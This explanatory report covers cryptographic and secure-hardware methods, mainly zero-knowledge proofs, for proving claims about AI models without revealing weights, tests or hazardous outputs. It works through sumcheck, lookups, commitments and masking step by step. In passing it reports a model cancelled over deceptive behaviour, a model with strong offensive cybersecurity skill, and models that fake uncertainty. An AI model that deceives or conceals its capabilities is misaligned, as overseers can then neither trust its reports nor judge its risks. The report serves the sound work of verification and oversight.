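# Cryptographic and secure-hardware methods for proving claims about AI models without revealing them

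## What does it mean to prove a claim about a model without revealing it?

An AI developer knows things about its models that outsiders can't check, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. Cryptography and secure hardware partly solve this problem. A developer can use a mathematical proof or a specially protected processor to try to convince outsiders that a specific claim about a model is true, such as that it scored 87% on a certain test, while keeping the model secret.

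These methods would matter most where the evidence is itself dangerous. Suppose a developer stops work on a model because a test showed that it could help someone do serious harm, and publishing the result would provide some of that help. We can call such evidence a hazardous finding. Outsiders who hear the announcement but can't see the evidence don't know whether the finding is real, an excuse for dropping a model that disappointed or cost too much to run, or a boast about how powerful the company's products have become.

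Developers have already held back releases on grounds like these. In 2019 OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Instead of putting the model on general sale, Anthropic gave selected software companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the researchers worried mainly that the model could turn individual software flaws into working attack components and then chain those into a complete attack. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1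 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain from looking far ahead of its competitors. The article still favours believing the company, because of the gravity of the warning and because the firms that joined Glasswing included Google, a direct competitor. The gravity of a claim is not much evidence for it, although some details could be checked, since Anthropic described several flaws that software maintainers had by then patched. Google's participation seems the better reason, since a competitor has little motive to flatter Anthropic. But this reassurance depends on having a competitor inside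 the programme, and everyone else has to infer what it saw from how it behaved.

The disagreement has since sharpened. Staff at both companies believe some unreleased models are too powerful to release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which draws on reporting by Axios. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the labs would have to shut down if their models prove unsafe, while calling the fears a distraction. His condition is hard to apply when the labs cannot safely show him the proof.

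### Verifiable claims

The wider agenda goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which observed that AI developers had published many ethical principles but very little that anyone could check. The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false, and for which people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely they are to be true.

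"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed ten mechanisms for supporting claims about AI systems. Four concern institutions: outside audits, exercises that attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. Three concern software: logs of how developers built and ran a system, research into how models work internally, and techniques for protecting private data during machine learning. The last three concern hardware: secure hardware for AI chips, careful measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics. Where evidence is too sensitive to publish, the paper relies mostly on auditors with privileged access. None of its ten recommendations names zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic method that has since attracted the most interest for proving claims about a model without revealing it.

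Brundage and colleagues used "verify" loosely, to mean showing that something is likely. They distinguished this from formal verification, which aims at mathematical certainty under stated assumptions. Cryptographic proofs are at the strict end of that range, and the claims they can cover are correspondingly narrow.

Most of the claims considered in the 2020 paper are reassuring ones, in which a developer tells the public that its system is safe, fair or private. A developer that pauses because of a hazardous finding is making an alarming claim. A sceptic would ask what the developer failed to look for in the first case, and whether it made up the finding in the second. Proof is better suited to settling the second doubt, because a single genuine performance shows that a model can do something, whereas no number of failures quite shows that it can't.

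A laboratory that pauses also has to convince its competitors, which matters more than convincing the public. Brundage and colleagues argue that rivals who cannot check one another's conduct each have reason to cut corners. Discussing arms control, they note that states may assume others are cheating and start to cheat themselves. A laboratory that wants its competitors to pause too has to convince people who would profit from continuing.

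### What has to stay secret

"Without revealing it" can refer to three different secrets, with different owners.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons developers guard them. A leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and a stolen copy could reach people who would misuse it. Developers may also want to withhold other internal data, since an outsider could use some of it to reconstruct the model.

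The test belongs to the evaluator, who may need to keep it secret. If the questions leak to the developer, they may end up in training data, and after that a good score shows only that the model was trained on them. Some tests also contain dangerous information. An evaluator who measures hacking ability may have sensitive attack techniques that governments would not want circulated.

Bucknall and colleagues formalize the conflict between developer and evaluator. Each party has things it wants to keep private and things it needs from the other. A privacy problem arises when one party needs something the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem arises when this happens in both directions. They argue that existing arrangements for outside testing mostly protect the developer and do little for the evaluator.

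A dangerous output, such as a working attack program or a method for making a weapon, does not fit that two-sided picture, because the parties want to keep it from everyone else rather than from each other for commercial advantage. Both may have seen it, and a leak would mostly harm people unconnected to either. For a developer that has paused, this is the secret that matters, and a method that protects the weights perfectly may do nothing to protect it.

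Evaluators also need to know exactly which model they tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could release a different version from the one tested. They add that evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities often want a copy without the usual safeguards. A hazardous finding may therefore concern a model that no customer will ever use, so any claim about it must specify which set of weights it covers.

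### Prover, verifier, statement, witness

In cryptography, a prover makes a public claim, called the statement, and a verifier checks it. The secret data that makes the statement true is called the witness. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover convinces the verifier that the statement is true without revealing anything else about the witness.

A simple game shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A woman has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. She wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ without letting him know which ball is which. The friend holds both balls behind his back, shows her one and hides it again. He then secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to switch balls before showing her one a second time, and she says whether he switched. If the colours differ, she can always answer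 correctly. If they were the same, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- **Completeness**: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier ends up convinced.
- **Soundness**: if the statement is false, a cheating prover gets it past the verifier only with negligible probability. More rounds push that probability down as far as anyone likes.
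- **Zero knowledge**: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

The last property seems the hardest to pin down. The usual definition requires that someone without the secret could produce a transcript indistinguishable from the real one, in which case the real one cannot have revealed the secret. The friend could have written out the whole exchange by himself, because he knew in every round whether he had switched. However, a recording of the game convinces nobody else, since the two of them could have staged it. A developer with a sceptical public needs a single message that anyone can check at any time. Cryptographers have built such proofs, and the short ones are called SNARKs. Some SNARKs are also zero-knowledge.

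The prover must also be unable to change the secret partway through. The usual tool is a hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated string, and for a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. A developer can therefore publish a hash of its weights to commit to them without showing them. A published value like this is called a commitment. If the secret is short or guessable, the developer mixes in random characters before hashing so that outsiders can't find it by hashing guesses. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could give each model version an arbitrary identifier. A hash would serve the same purpose and require less trust, because the developer can't later attach it to different weights.

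*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof in terms of a public statement *x*, a witness *w* and a circuit *C*, which is a computation broken down into elementary arithmetic. The prover claims to have a *w* for which *C(x, w)* = 0, which means that every check passed. The prover runs one algorithm on *x* and *w* to produce a proof. The verifier runs another on *x* and the proof, and gets "accept" or "reject". The verifier's algorithm never receives the witness, and checking usually takes far less work than proving.

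In the simplest example, a company runs a model for a client. The client's input and the model's answer are public, the weights are the witness, and the circuit checks that these weights turn this input into this answer. That alone proves very little, because for almost any answer, some set of weights would produce it. The statement therefore also needs a commitment, so that the proof shows the weights match a published hash. The verifier also wants to know that the developer has these weights, not merely that matching weights exist. Cryptographers call a proof with this stronger guarantee a proof of knowledge.

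Another method uses a secure enclave, an isolated, memory-encrypted part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, that lets an outsider confirm which software the enclave is running. The outsider has to trust the chip's maker and design, rather than the cryptographic assumptions behind a zero-knowledge proof.

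### Five claims, from easiest to hardest

A developer with a hazardous finding might want to establish any of the following.

| Claim | What outsiders see | What stays secret | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| This record existed on this date | A dated hash | The record, until someone opens it | Hashing the record and comparing |
| This output came from this committed model | Hash of the weights; the prompt and output, or hashes of them | The weights | One run of the model |
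| This model got this score on this committed test | Hashes of the weights and the test; the score | The weights, questions and answers | Running and marking every question |
| The developer trained this model in this way | Hashes of the data and the final weights; the training recipe | The data and the weights | Following the computation from data to weights |
| This result shows real danger | Whatever the developer can safely describe | The dangerous output, often the test too | No agreed procedure |

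The dated record needs only a hash. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company published hashes of the details and promised to reveal them once fixes were in place. Anyone can then hash the released text and confirm that Anthropic had it in April. Until then, no one can tell from the hash whether the hidden text describes a devastating flaw or is nonsense. The method also works only if the secret eventually becomes safe to publish. A software flaw stops being dangerous once people have patched it, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous, so a developer who published a hash of one could hardly ever reveal the text.

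A proof about an output shows that a particular set of weights produced it from a particular prompt. If the output is an alarming piece of text, the proof rules out a textbook, a member of staff or another model as its source. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable inference, and its ordinary commercial use is to show that a company ran the model its customer asked for.

Proving a model's test score, which Peng and colleagues discuss under verifiable testing, works better with two commitments. The evaluator should commit to the test before the developer could tune a model to it, and the developer should commit to the weights before seeing any questions. The proof can cover the grading only if a program can do it. If a panel of biologists has to grade the answers, their grades enter the proof as unverified inputs.

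The claim about training matters even for a developer that only wants to show danger, because a company could stage a frightening result by training a model on the test answers. The score and the proof of it would both still be genuine. To rule this out, someone has to compare the training data with the test, which Bucknall and colleagues call crucial to interpreting any evaluation. This comparison is also by far the largest computation of the four.

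### Danger is a judgement

The first four claims in the table are facts about computations. For each, someone could in principle write a program that takes the secret data and returns yes or no, and everyone would agree on what the program should do. No such program exists for the claim "this result shows real danger."

A proof might show that a model answered 90 of 100 difficult questions about pathogens correctly. Whether the model is dangerous depends on whether the answers would help someone who lacks laboratory skills, whether that person could have found them in a library, and whether the questions cover the steps that actually stop people from building weapons. Experts could disagree about this even if they saw every question and answer, though secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle.

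Brundage and colleagues describe a framework, used by engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants, in which a claim rests on evidence and an argument connects the two. A zero-knowledge proof can make the evidence very strong, but it doesn't strengthen the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Brundage and colleagues also observe that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that society tends to care about the general ones.

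A developer can partly solve this problem by agreeing on a threshold in advance, so that any model scoring above 80, say, counts as dangerous. Proving that a model crossed the threshold is then a matter of computation. But somebody had to choose the test and the threshold, and outsiders who distrust the developer will want to know who. Software attacks require the least human judgment, because a program can run the attack and check whether it works, but people still have to judge how much damage it would do in the world.

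### The statement is public

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the witness. In the formal version above, the verifier's algorithm takes *x* as an input, and both sides need to know the circuit *C* because the keys for making and checking proofs depend on it. So the verifier has to know what is being proved. This is harmless when the statement is "the model with this hash scored 87 on the test with that hash", but it is a serious problem when the statement itself is sensitive.

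A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing to the verifier beyond the truth of the statement, but that truth can itself be hazardous. Suppose a developer proves that its model found a way to take control of a particular brand of industrial controller. Even if the proof kept every line of the attack secret, attackers would learn which product to study and that a working attack on it exists.

A developer could make the claim less specific. The statement that the model found "a serious flaw in widely used software" would tell attackers little they could use, but a circuit can't check it, and a checkable version may be too weak to justify a pause.

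The developer could instead keep the checking program and the model's output secret, publish only cryptographic commitments to them, and prove that the program returned "dangerous" when run on the output. The proof would be valid but have no practical value by itself, because a program that returns "dangerous" for every input would also satisfy the statement. Secret prompts have the same weakness. A developer could paste a weapon recipe into the prompt, ask the model to repeat it, and truthfully prove that the model produced a weapon recipe. Outsiders can't judge for themselves any part of the claim that is hidden behind a commitment.

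The remaining option is to show the full statement to only a few people. An evaluator with security clearance could read the secret checking program, confirm that it tests for something real, and vouch for its hash. The public could then check the proof against that hash. They would not have to trust the developer to have done the computation correctly, but they would have to take the evaluator's word for what the result means.

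## How does a zero-knowledge proof of a test result work?

A proof of a test score consists mostly of smaller proofs, each showing that the committed model gives a particular answer to a particular question. Computing the score then only requires marking and counting the answers, so nearly all of the difficulty is in proving a single answer.

Checking a model's answer by running the model again requires its weights. A proof replaces the rerun with a few checks at random points. The prover has to put the whole computation into a form in which one wrong number anywhere would almost certainly make those checks fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the steps of a recent system that does this for complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model with about 32 billion weights. Sable leaves out the last step, the masking that makes a proof zero-knowledge, but other systems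 include it.

### Fixing the model in whole numbers

The developer first commits to the weights. Sable uses a Merkle tree, which identifies the weights as a single hash of the whole file would, but also lets later steps look at a few pieces of data without touching the rest. The developer cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. It publishes that value. It can later reveal one block along with the few hashes on the path to the top, and anyone can confirm that the block was in the original data.

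The developer also has to make an integer version of the model, a copy that uses whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result. Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, where a chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. Solberg notes that results also vary with the software and with how the server groups requests, and that one different word changes every word after it. In Sable, every weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127, with a power of two to keep track of the scale. The rules for rounding, choosing the next word and stopping are also exact. The proof covers only the integer version, which can answer differently from the original and tends to be slightly less accurate.

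### Turning layers into equations

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, which in the simplest case means arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 makes 13. Sable's prime is 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, or about 2.1 billion, small enough that each number fits in a 32-bit word of memory.

Each layer of a language model combines matrix multiplications, which are already equations, with steps such as rounding, which are harder to express as equations. Suppose the model must divide 1,003 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number. The prover supplies an answer *c* and a remainder *u* that satisfy 1,003 + 8 = 16*c* + *u*, with *u* between 0 and 15. Only *c* = 63 and *u* = 3 fit. Without the limit on *u*, a prover could claim that *c* is 10 and *u* is 851, and the equation would still hold.

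An equation can also hold modulo the prime but be false in ordinary arithmetic, as 60 + 50 = 13 does modulo 97, and a cheating prover could use this to get a wrong result accepted. Sable guards against this by keeping every quantity too small to wrap around. The sums in its ordinary layers have at most 2<sup>15</sup> terms, each the product of two numbers no larger than 127, so they stay below 2<sup>29</sup>. Solberg derives a similar bound for every type of equation in the system.

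### Checking a long sum

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, lets a verifier check a claimed total without adding up the terms.

Take the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*, modulo 97. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four possible values: *f*(0, 0) = 0, *f*(1, 0) = 2, *f*(0, 1) = 3 and *f*(1, 1) = 6. The prover claims that they add up to 11.

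The prover first sums *f* over *y* only, leaving the other input as an unknown *X*, and sends the result, 5*X* + 3. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for *X*, gets 3 and 8, and checks that they add up to 11. It then picks a random number as a challenge, say 5, and substitutes that for *X*, which gives 28. If the prover computed 5*X* + 3 correctly, *f*(5, 0) and *f*(5, 1) must add up to 28.

The prover now sends *f*(5, *Y*), which is 10 + 8*Y*. The verifier sets *Y* to 0 and 1, gets 10 and 18, and checks that they add up to 28. It then picks a second challenge, 7, and gets 66 from 10 + 8*Y*. The verifier also works out *f*(5, 7) directly from the formula, as 10 + 21 + 35, and accepts because this is also 66.

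The original sum uses only 0 and 1 for *x* and *y*, so the inputs 5 and 7 have no meaning in it. They are useful because *f* is a polynomial, and a prover who lies about its values at 0 and 1 will also be wrong at almost every other input.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the total is 12. The honest message 5*X* + 3 would fail immediately because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so the prover sends 6*X* + 3, whose values are 3 and 9. At the challenge 5, this message gives 33, while the true value is 28. The prover's next message must therefore have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 33, so it sends 10 + 13*Y*, whose values are 10 and 23. At the challenge 7, this gives 101, which is 4 modulo 97. The verifier computes *f*(5, 7) itself, gets 66 instead of 4, and rejects the claim.

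The cheating prover could have passed by luck. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false first message agrees with the true one for at most one challenge out of 97. If the verifier picks that challenge, the prover can be honest from then on and pass. Otherwise it has to lie again in the second round, where it again has at most one chance in 97. Its overall chance of passing is therefore at most 2/97, or about 2%.

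In general, a cheating prover's chance of passing is at most *nd* divided by the size of the field, where *n* is the number of rounds and *d* is the highest power of any variable. Sable draws its sumcheck challenges from an extended field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, so in a sumcheck with 40 rounds and *d* = 3, that chance is at most about 1 in 2<sup>117</sup>.

The verifier could add up four terms faster than it could run the protocol. But a sum over 30 variables has over a billion terms, and the verifier still needs only 30 short messages and one value of *f* to check it.

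### From sums to matrix products

To use sumcheck on a model, the prover must treat the model's numbers as a polynomial. The list 0, 2, 3, 6 contains the four values of *f* above, and *f* is the only polynomial without squares or higher powers that takes those values at those inputs. Likewise, any list of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers corresponds to exactly one such polynomial in *n* variables, called the list's multilinear extension. For a matrix, some of the variables specify the row and the rest the column.

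Suppose the model multiplies matrix *A* by matrix *B* to get *C*. Each entry of *C* is the sum, over an index *k*, of an entry of *A* times an entry of *B*. The same relation holds between the three polynomials, even at a random row point *r* and column point *s* that correspond to no actual entry:

*C*(*r*, *s*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *A*(*r*, *k*) × *B*(*k*, *s*)

The verifier picks *r* and *s* at random, and the two sides run a sumcheck over *k*. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so checking it at (*r*, *s*) will very probably expose the error. The sumcheck adds modest work for the prover. Multiplying two square matrices 5,000 numbers wide takes 125 billion multiplications, while the added work grows with the number of entries, which is 25 million per matrix.

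At the end the verifier holds two claims, one about *A* and one about *B*, each at a random point. In a typical layer *B* contains weights, so the prover can prove that claim using its commitment to the weights. *A* is the output of the previous layer, so the claim about it becomes the starting point for proving that layer. The proof therefore runs backwards through the model, from output to input.

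### Looking up everything else

Some steps are hard to write as short equations. Language models use exponentials, for example, to decide how much attention to give each earlier word. Sable rounds such functions to whole numbers and lists their values in a public table. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. The same method handles limits like the one on the remainder *u* above, since checking that *u* is between 0 and 15 is the same as checking that it appears in a list of those 16 numbers.

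Sable uses a lookup method called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 3. It says how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks this identity:

1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3) = 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry is used. If the prover had included a 5, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 5), and nothing on the right could match it. The verifier therefore tests the identity at one random value of *Z*, using sumchecks to add up the fractions.

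This check can fail in a finite field. Modulo 97, a prover that used the forbidden value 5 exactly 97 times would add 97/(*Z* − 5) to the left side, which is zero, so the check would not detect the forbidden value. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this flaw. It matters in practice because Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), over 300 times the size of its prime. Solberg prevents the problem by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than the prime.

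The verifier must not take the lookup tables from the party it is checking, because a server that supplies its own table of exponentials can change what the model computes and still pass every lookup check.

### Opening the commitment

The remaining claims are about committed data, such as that the polynomial for a list of weights equals 66 at the point (5, 7). The prover shows this by folding the list. With the earlier list 0, 2, 3, 6 and the challenge 5, each neighbouring pair (*a*, *b*) becomes the single number (1 − 5)*a* + 5*b*, so the list shrinks to 10, 18. Folding again with the challenge 7 gives (1 − 7) × 10 + 7 × 18, which is 66.

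The verifier still needs to know that the prover folded the list it had committed to. Before committing, the prover stretches each list to twice its length with a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code in which any half of the symbols determine all the others. The encodings of two different lists then differ in at least about half their positions, so a prover can't cheat by altering just one. The prover also commits to the folded versions as it goes. The verifier asks to see a few random positions and checks that each folded symbol follows from the pair of symbols it was computed from. Sable uses a method of this kind called BaseFold and opens every column of weights at 153 random positions.

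### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has had to be present to choose the challenges. The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, removes this requirement. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent up to that point. In the small example, it would hash the function, the claimed total and the message 5*X* + 3, and reduce the result modulo 97. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes. The proof becomes a single file, which is what a developer needs when trying to convince a sceptical public.

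The order matters because a prover who knows a challenge in advance can cheat. Suppose it knows that the first challenge will be 5 and wants to claim a false total of 12. It can send 48*X* + 79. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, and its value at 5 is 28, the correct value. The prover can then follow the rest of the protocol honestly and pass. Hashing the message to get the challenge prevents this, because changing the message also changes the challenge.

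However, a cheat can now retry in private until it gets a challenge it can pass. With a 2% chance per attempt, it would need about fifty tries. Solberg gives the general rule that a cheat's chance of succeeding is at most the error of the interactive version multiplied by the number of hashes it can compute. For Sable that error is 2<sup>−103</sup>, so a cheat that computed 2<sup>60</sup> hashes would have less than one chance in 8 trillion. This estimate treats the hash as a perfectly random function, a standard but unproven assumption.

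### Hiding the weights

None of these steps hides anything by itself. If the secret weights were 0, 2, 3 and 6, the messages 5*X* + 3 and 10 + 8*Y* would give the verifier three independent equations for four unknowns. A second proof with a different first challenge would let it solve for all four. Sable leaks its weights in the same way on a larger scale, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover every weight. The leak doesn't matter when the weights are already public, but it makes Sable unsuitable for a secret model.

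The usual remedy is to add random numbers that cancel out of the checks. Before the sumcheck, the prover picks a random polynomial as a mask, say 4 + 50*x* + 9*y*, commits to it and announces its total, 37. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the two sides run the sumcheck on *f* plus twice the mask, which should total 11 + 2 × 37 = 85. The prover's first message is 37 + 11*X*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 37 and 48, which add up to 85 as required. Because the mask was random, any other line that passes the check would have been equally likely, so the message reveals nothing about *f*.

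According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proofs about training, this requires one extra committed polynomial for each sumcheck. The prover must also mix fresh random numbers into the commitment and its openings, which would otherwise leak information about the weights. The architecture, rounding settings and lookup tables stay public. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes hiding the architecture as possible too, but most systems for large models don't attempt it.

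Masking may add little computation. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, reports that a tool from his company, Succinct, adds zero knowledge to proofs of this general type while increasing the prover's work by about 3%. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it rested on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

The program that makes the proofs can also leak information about the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) covers FlashProve, a research prototype that hides the weights, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic warned that someone who measured how long FlashProve takes to produce a proof might learn something about the weights, and the prototype does not address this problem.

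### From answers to a score

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to combine proofs of individual answers into a proof of a test result. They were concerned that a company could advertise one model's score and then serve its customers a cheaper model.

In their system, the developer converts the model into a standard file format, and software uses that file to produce a circuit and two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way, keeps each input and output, and makes a proof for each pair. The developer commits only to the weights, and every proof includes their hash, so a reader can see that all the answers came from the same model. The questions, the correct answers and, indirectly, the general type of network are public.

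The developer can publish all the proofs and let readers mark the answers. South and colleagues point out that readers can then look for things the test was not meant to measure, such as whether a face-recognition system works much better on white and male faces. The developer can instead make one further proof showing that the others are valid and that the score was calculated correctly from them, and publish only that proof and the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to audit the marking code. A developer with a hazardous finding would have to use the second method, because the first reveals the model's answers.

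For a language model, the statement must also fix how the model produces its answers. Most models choose each word partly at random, so a developer that wanted a frightening result could rerun a question until it got one. In Sable, the random choices depend on a number that the verifier supplies, which removes most of this freedom. The statement also includes the stopping rule, because otherwise the first half of an answer would pass as complete, even if the full answer meant the opposite.

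South and colleagues also describe how a user could check later that the provider is still serving the model that was tested. The user sends a question, receives an answer, and challenges the provider to prove that the answer came from weights with the published hash. Each challenge checks only one answer, but repeated random challenges can catch a provider that switches models occasionally. If a provider used a cheaper model for one request in ten, fifty random challenges would have about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one substitution. The provider can answer customers immediately and generate proofs afterwards, so challenges need not slow down the service.

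South and colleagues tried the system on eight models, starting with a linear regression of about 30 parameters. The largest, part of an image generator, had about a million. The most demanding was a 250,000-parameter version of nanoGPT, a small language model, which they ran on a sample of programming problems. Each nanoGPT proof took about 46 minutes, and a language model needs one proof for each token it writes. They acknowledged that leading models were out of reach.

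### What came after

South and colleagues used tools from 2024 that are now outdated. They compiled each model into a general-purpose circuit, and the key for making nanoGPT proofs took up 219 gigabytes. Later systems improved greatly by building on sumcheck and lookups, which suit the large matrix products in neural networks. According to Solberg, zkLLM, also from 2024, already handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Jolt Atlas* still uses the nanoGPT model as a small test case, alongside a model 500 times its size.

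FlashProve was the largest step. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its academic and industrial collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. They also wrote a machine-checked proof that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The machine-checked proof covers the protocol and a slow reference verifier, but not the program that generates the zero-knowledge proofs, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

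The basic procedure from 2024 has changed less than the tools. In FlashProve, the provider still publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each reply. One use Anthropic suggests is letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one on offer. Turning the replies into a score still requires the marking step that South and colleagues described.

The later check on the served model is harder than it first looked, because providers normally serve the floating-point model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the integer version in FlashProve, and none matched the integer version's first choice at every word. An honest provider serving the floating-point model would therefore fail a strict check. The provider could instead serve the integer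 version to customers, or the verifier could allow some deviation, which would make it easier for a slightly different model to pass. A developer that has paused and serves the model to nobody largely avoids this problem, because it only has to run the integer version once, on the test.

### When the test is secret too

Hiding the test from the public is cryptographically easy. The developer includes the questions and answers in the witness and publishes only the score and a hash of the test. South and colleagues warn that such results are "information-free in a vacuum", since a score of 90 on an unknown test could mean anything. The hash helps when it connects the score to something outsiders already know. For example, matching hashes can show that two models took the same hidden test, or a regulator can vouch for a test that many developers use. A developer can also separately prove facts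 about the test, such as how many questions it contains, and tie those proofs to the same hash.

The reliability of a score depends on who commits to the test. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), a method for catching companies whose models fake uncertainty, the company commits to both the model and the reference data. The proof shows that the company computed the result correctly on that data, but the auditor needs another reason to trust the data. A developer that writes its own hazard test could choose questions it knows the model will get right, so the evaluator should commit to the test.

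Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof must hold the whole witness, so the evaluator must give its questions to the developer. The developer's commitment stops it from tuning the tested model to those questions, but it can tune its next model to them, so the test can be used only once. The proof must also hide each question from everyone else, which not every system does. For example, checking a FlashProve proof requires the question and the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to hide prompts and the model's private reasoning as well as the weights, but it is a single-author preprint, and part of its zero-knowledge argument is still open.

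If the evaluator refuses to hand over the test, neither side can make the proof alone. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for judging the value of data before a sale, uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide either the model or the data when the other is public. When both are secret, it uses two-party computation, in which each side holds scrambled pieces of the data and the two calculate together without seeing each other's secrets. This is usually far slower than running the model normally. The other option is to put the model and the test in a secure enclave.

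If the test and the answers are secret, the proof has to cover the marking too. Otherwise, a developer could prove that its model produced each answer and then announce any score. This isn't necessary with a public test, because anyone can compare the answers with the key.

For multiple-choice questions, marking takes only two equations. Number the options, and let *y* be the model's choice and *k* the correct one. The prover supplies a mark *b* and a helper number *t* such that:

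*b*(*y* − *k*) = 0 and (*y* − *k*)*t* = 1 − *b*

If the answer is right, *y* − *k* is zero, so the second equation makes *b* equal to 1. If the answer is wrong, the first equation makes *b* equal to 0, and the prover can always find a *t* that satisfies the second. For instance, when the model chooses option 4 and the answer is option 1, *t* is 65 modulo 97, because 3 × 65 is 195, which is 1 more than twice 97. The proof has to add up the marks over every question in the committed test, because a developer could otherwise leave out questions the model got wrong.

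The developer can also hide the exact score and prove only that it falls on one side of a limit. Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) did this in *ZKP-FedEval* for participants who train a model together but want to keep their data private. Each participant proves that the model's error on its data is below a set threshold without revealing the error itself. The researchers tested the method only on small networks that recognize handwritten digits and physical activities, but a developer could in principle use the same kind of proof to show that a model had crossed an agreed danger level.

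Longer answers are much harder to mark. If the model writes a program, the proof must show that the program ran and passed its tests, which South and colleagues considered much harder than publishing the code for others to run. If a second AI model marks the answers, the developer must also commit to that model and prove its outputs. Marks from human graders would enter the proof unverified, but the graders could sign them, and the proof could check the signatures to show that the developer had not altered them.

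## What do zero-knowledge proofs cost on large language models?

Proving one reply from a large language model takes tens of times as much computation as producing it. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the proof costs a few cents, so proving a test result is no longer too expensive. The harder limits are the length of text that one proof can cover and the need to prove an integer version of the model instead of the original.

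### Progress since 2024

In 2024, zkLLM, a system designed for language models, proved a 2,048-token run of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The prover also had to commit to the weights, which took another 986 seconds but happens only once per model. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a run of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor without a GPU.

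Solberg compares systems by dividing proving time by the number of parameters and tokens. zkLLM took about 30 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths on Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve took 0.56 trillionths on Llama 4 Maverick. The FlashProve figure counts only the parameters in use, because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into groups of weights and uses only a few groups for each token.

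Sable is therefore 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on this measure, but some of the speedup comes from better hardware. Its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, and those cores run faster. Adjusting only for the number of cores, Sable is 11 to 18 times faster. Sable also skips the masking that zkLLM includes.

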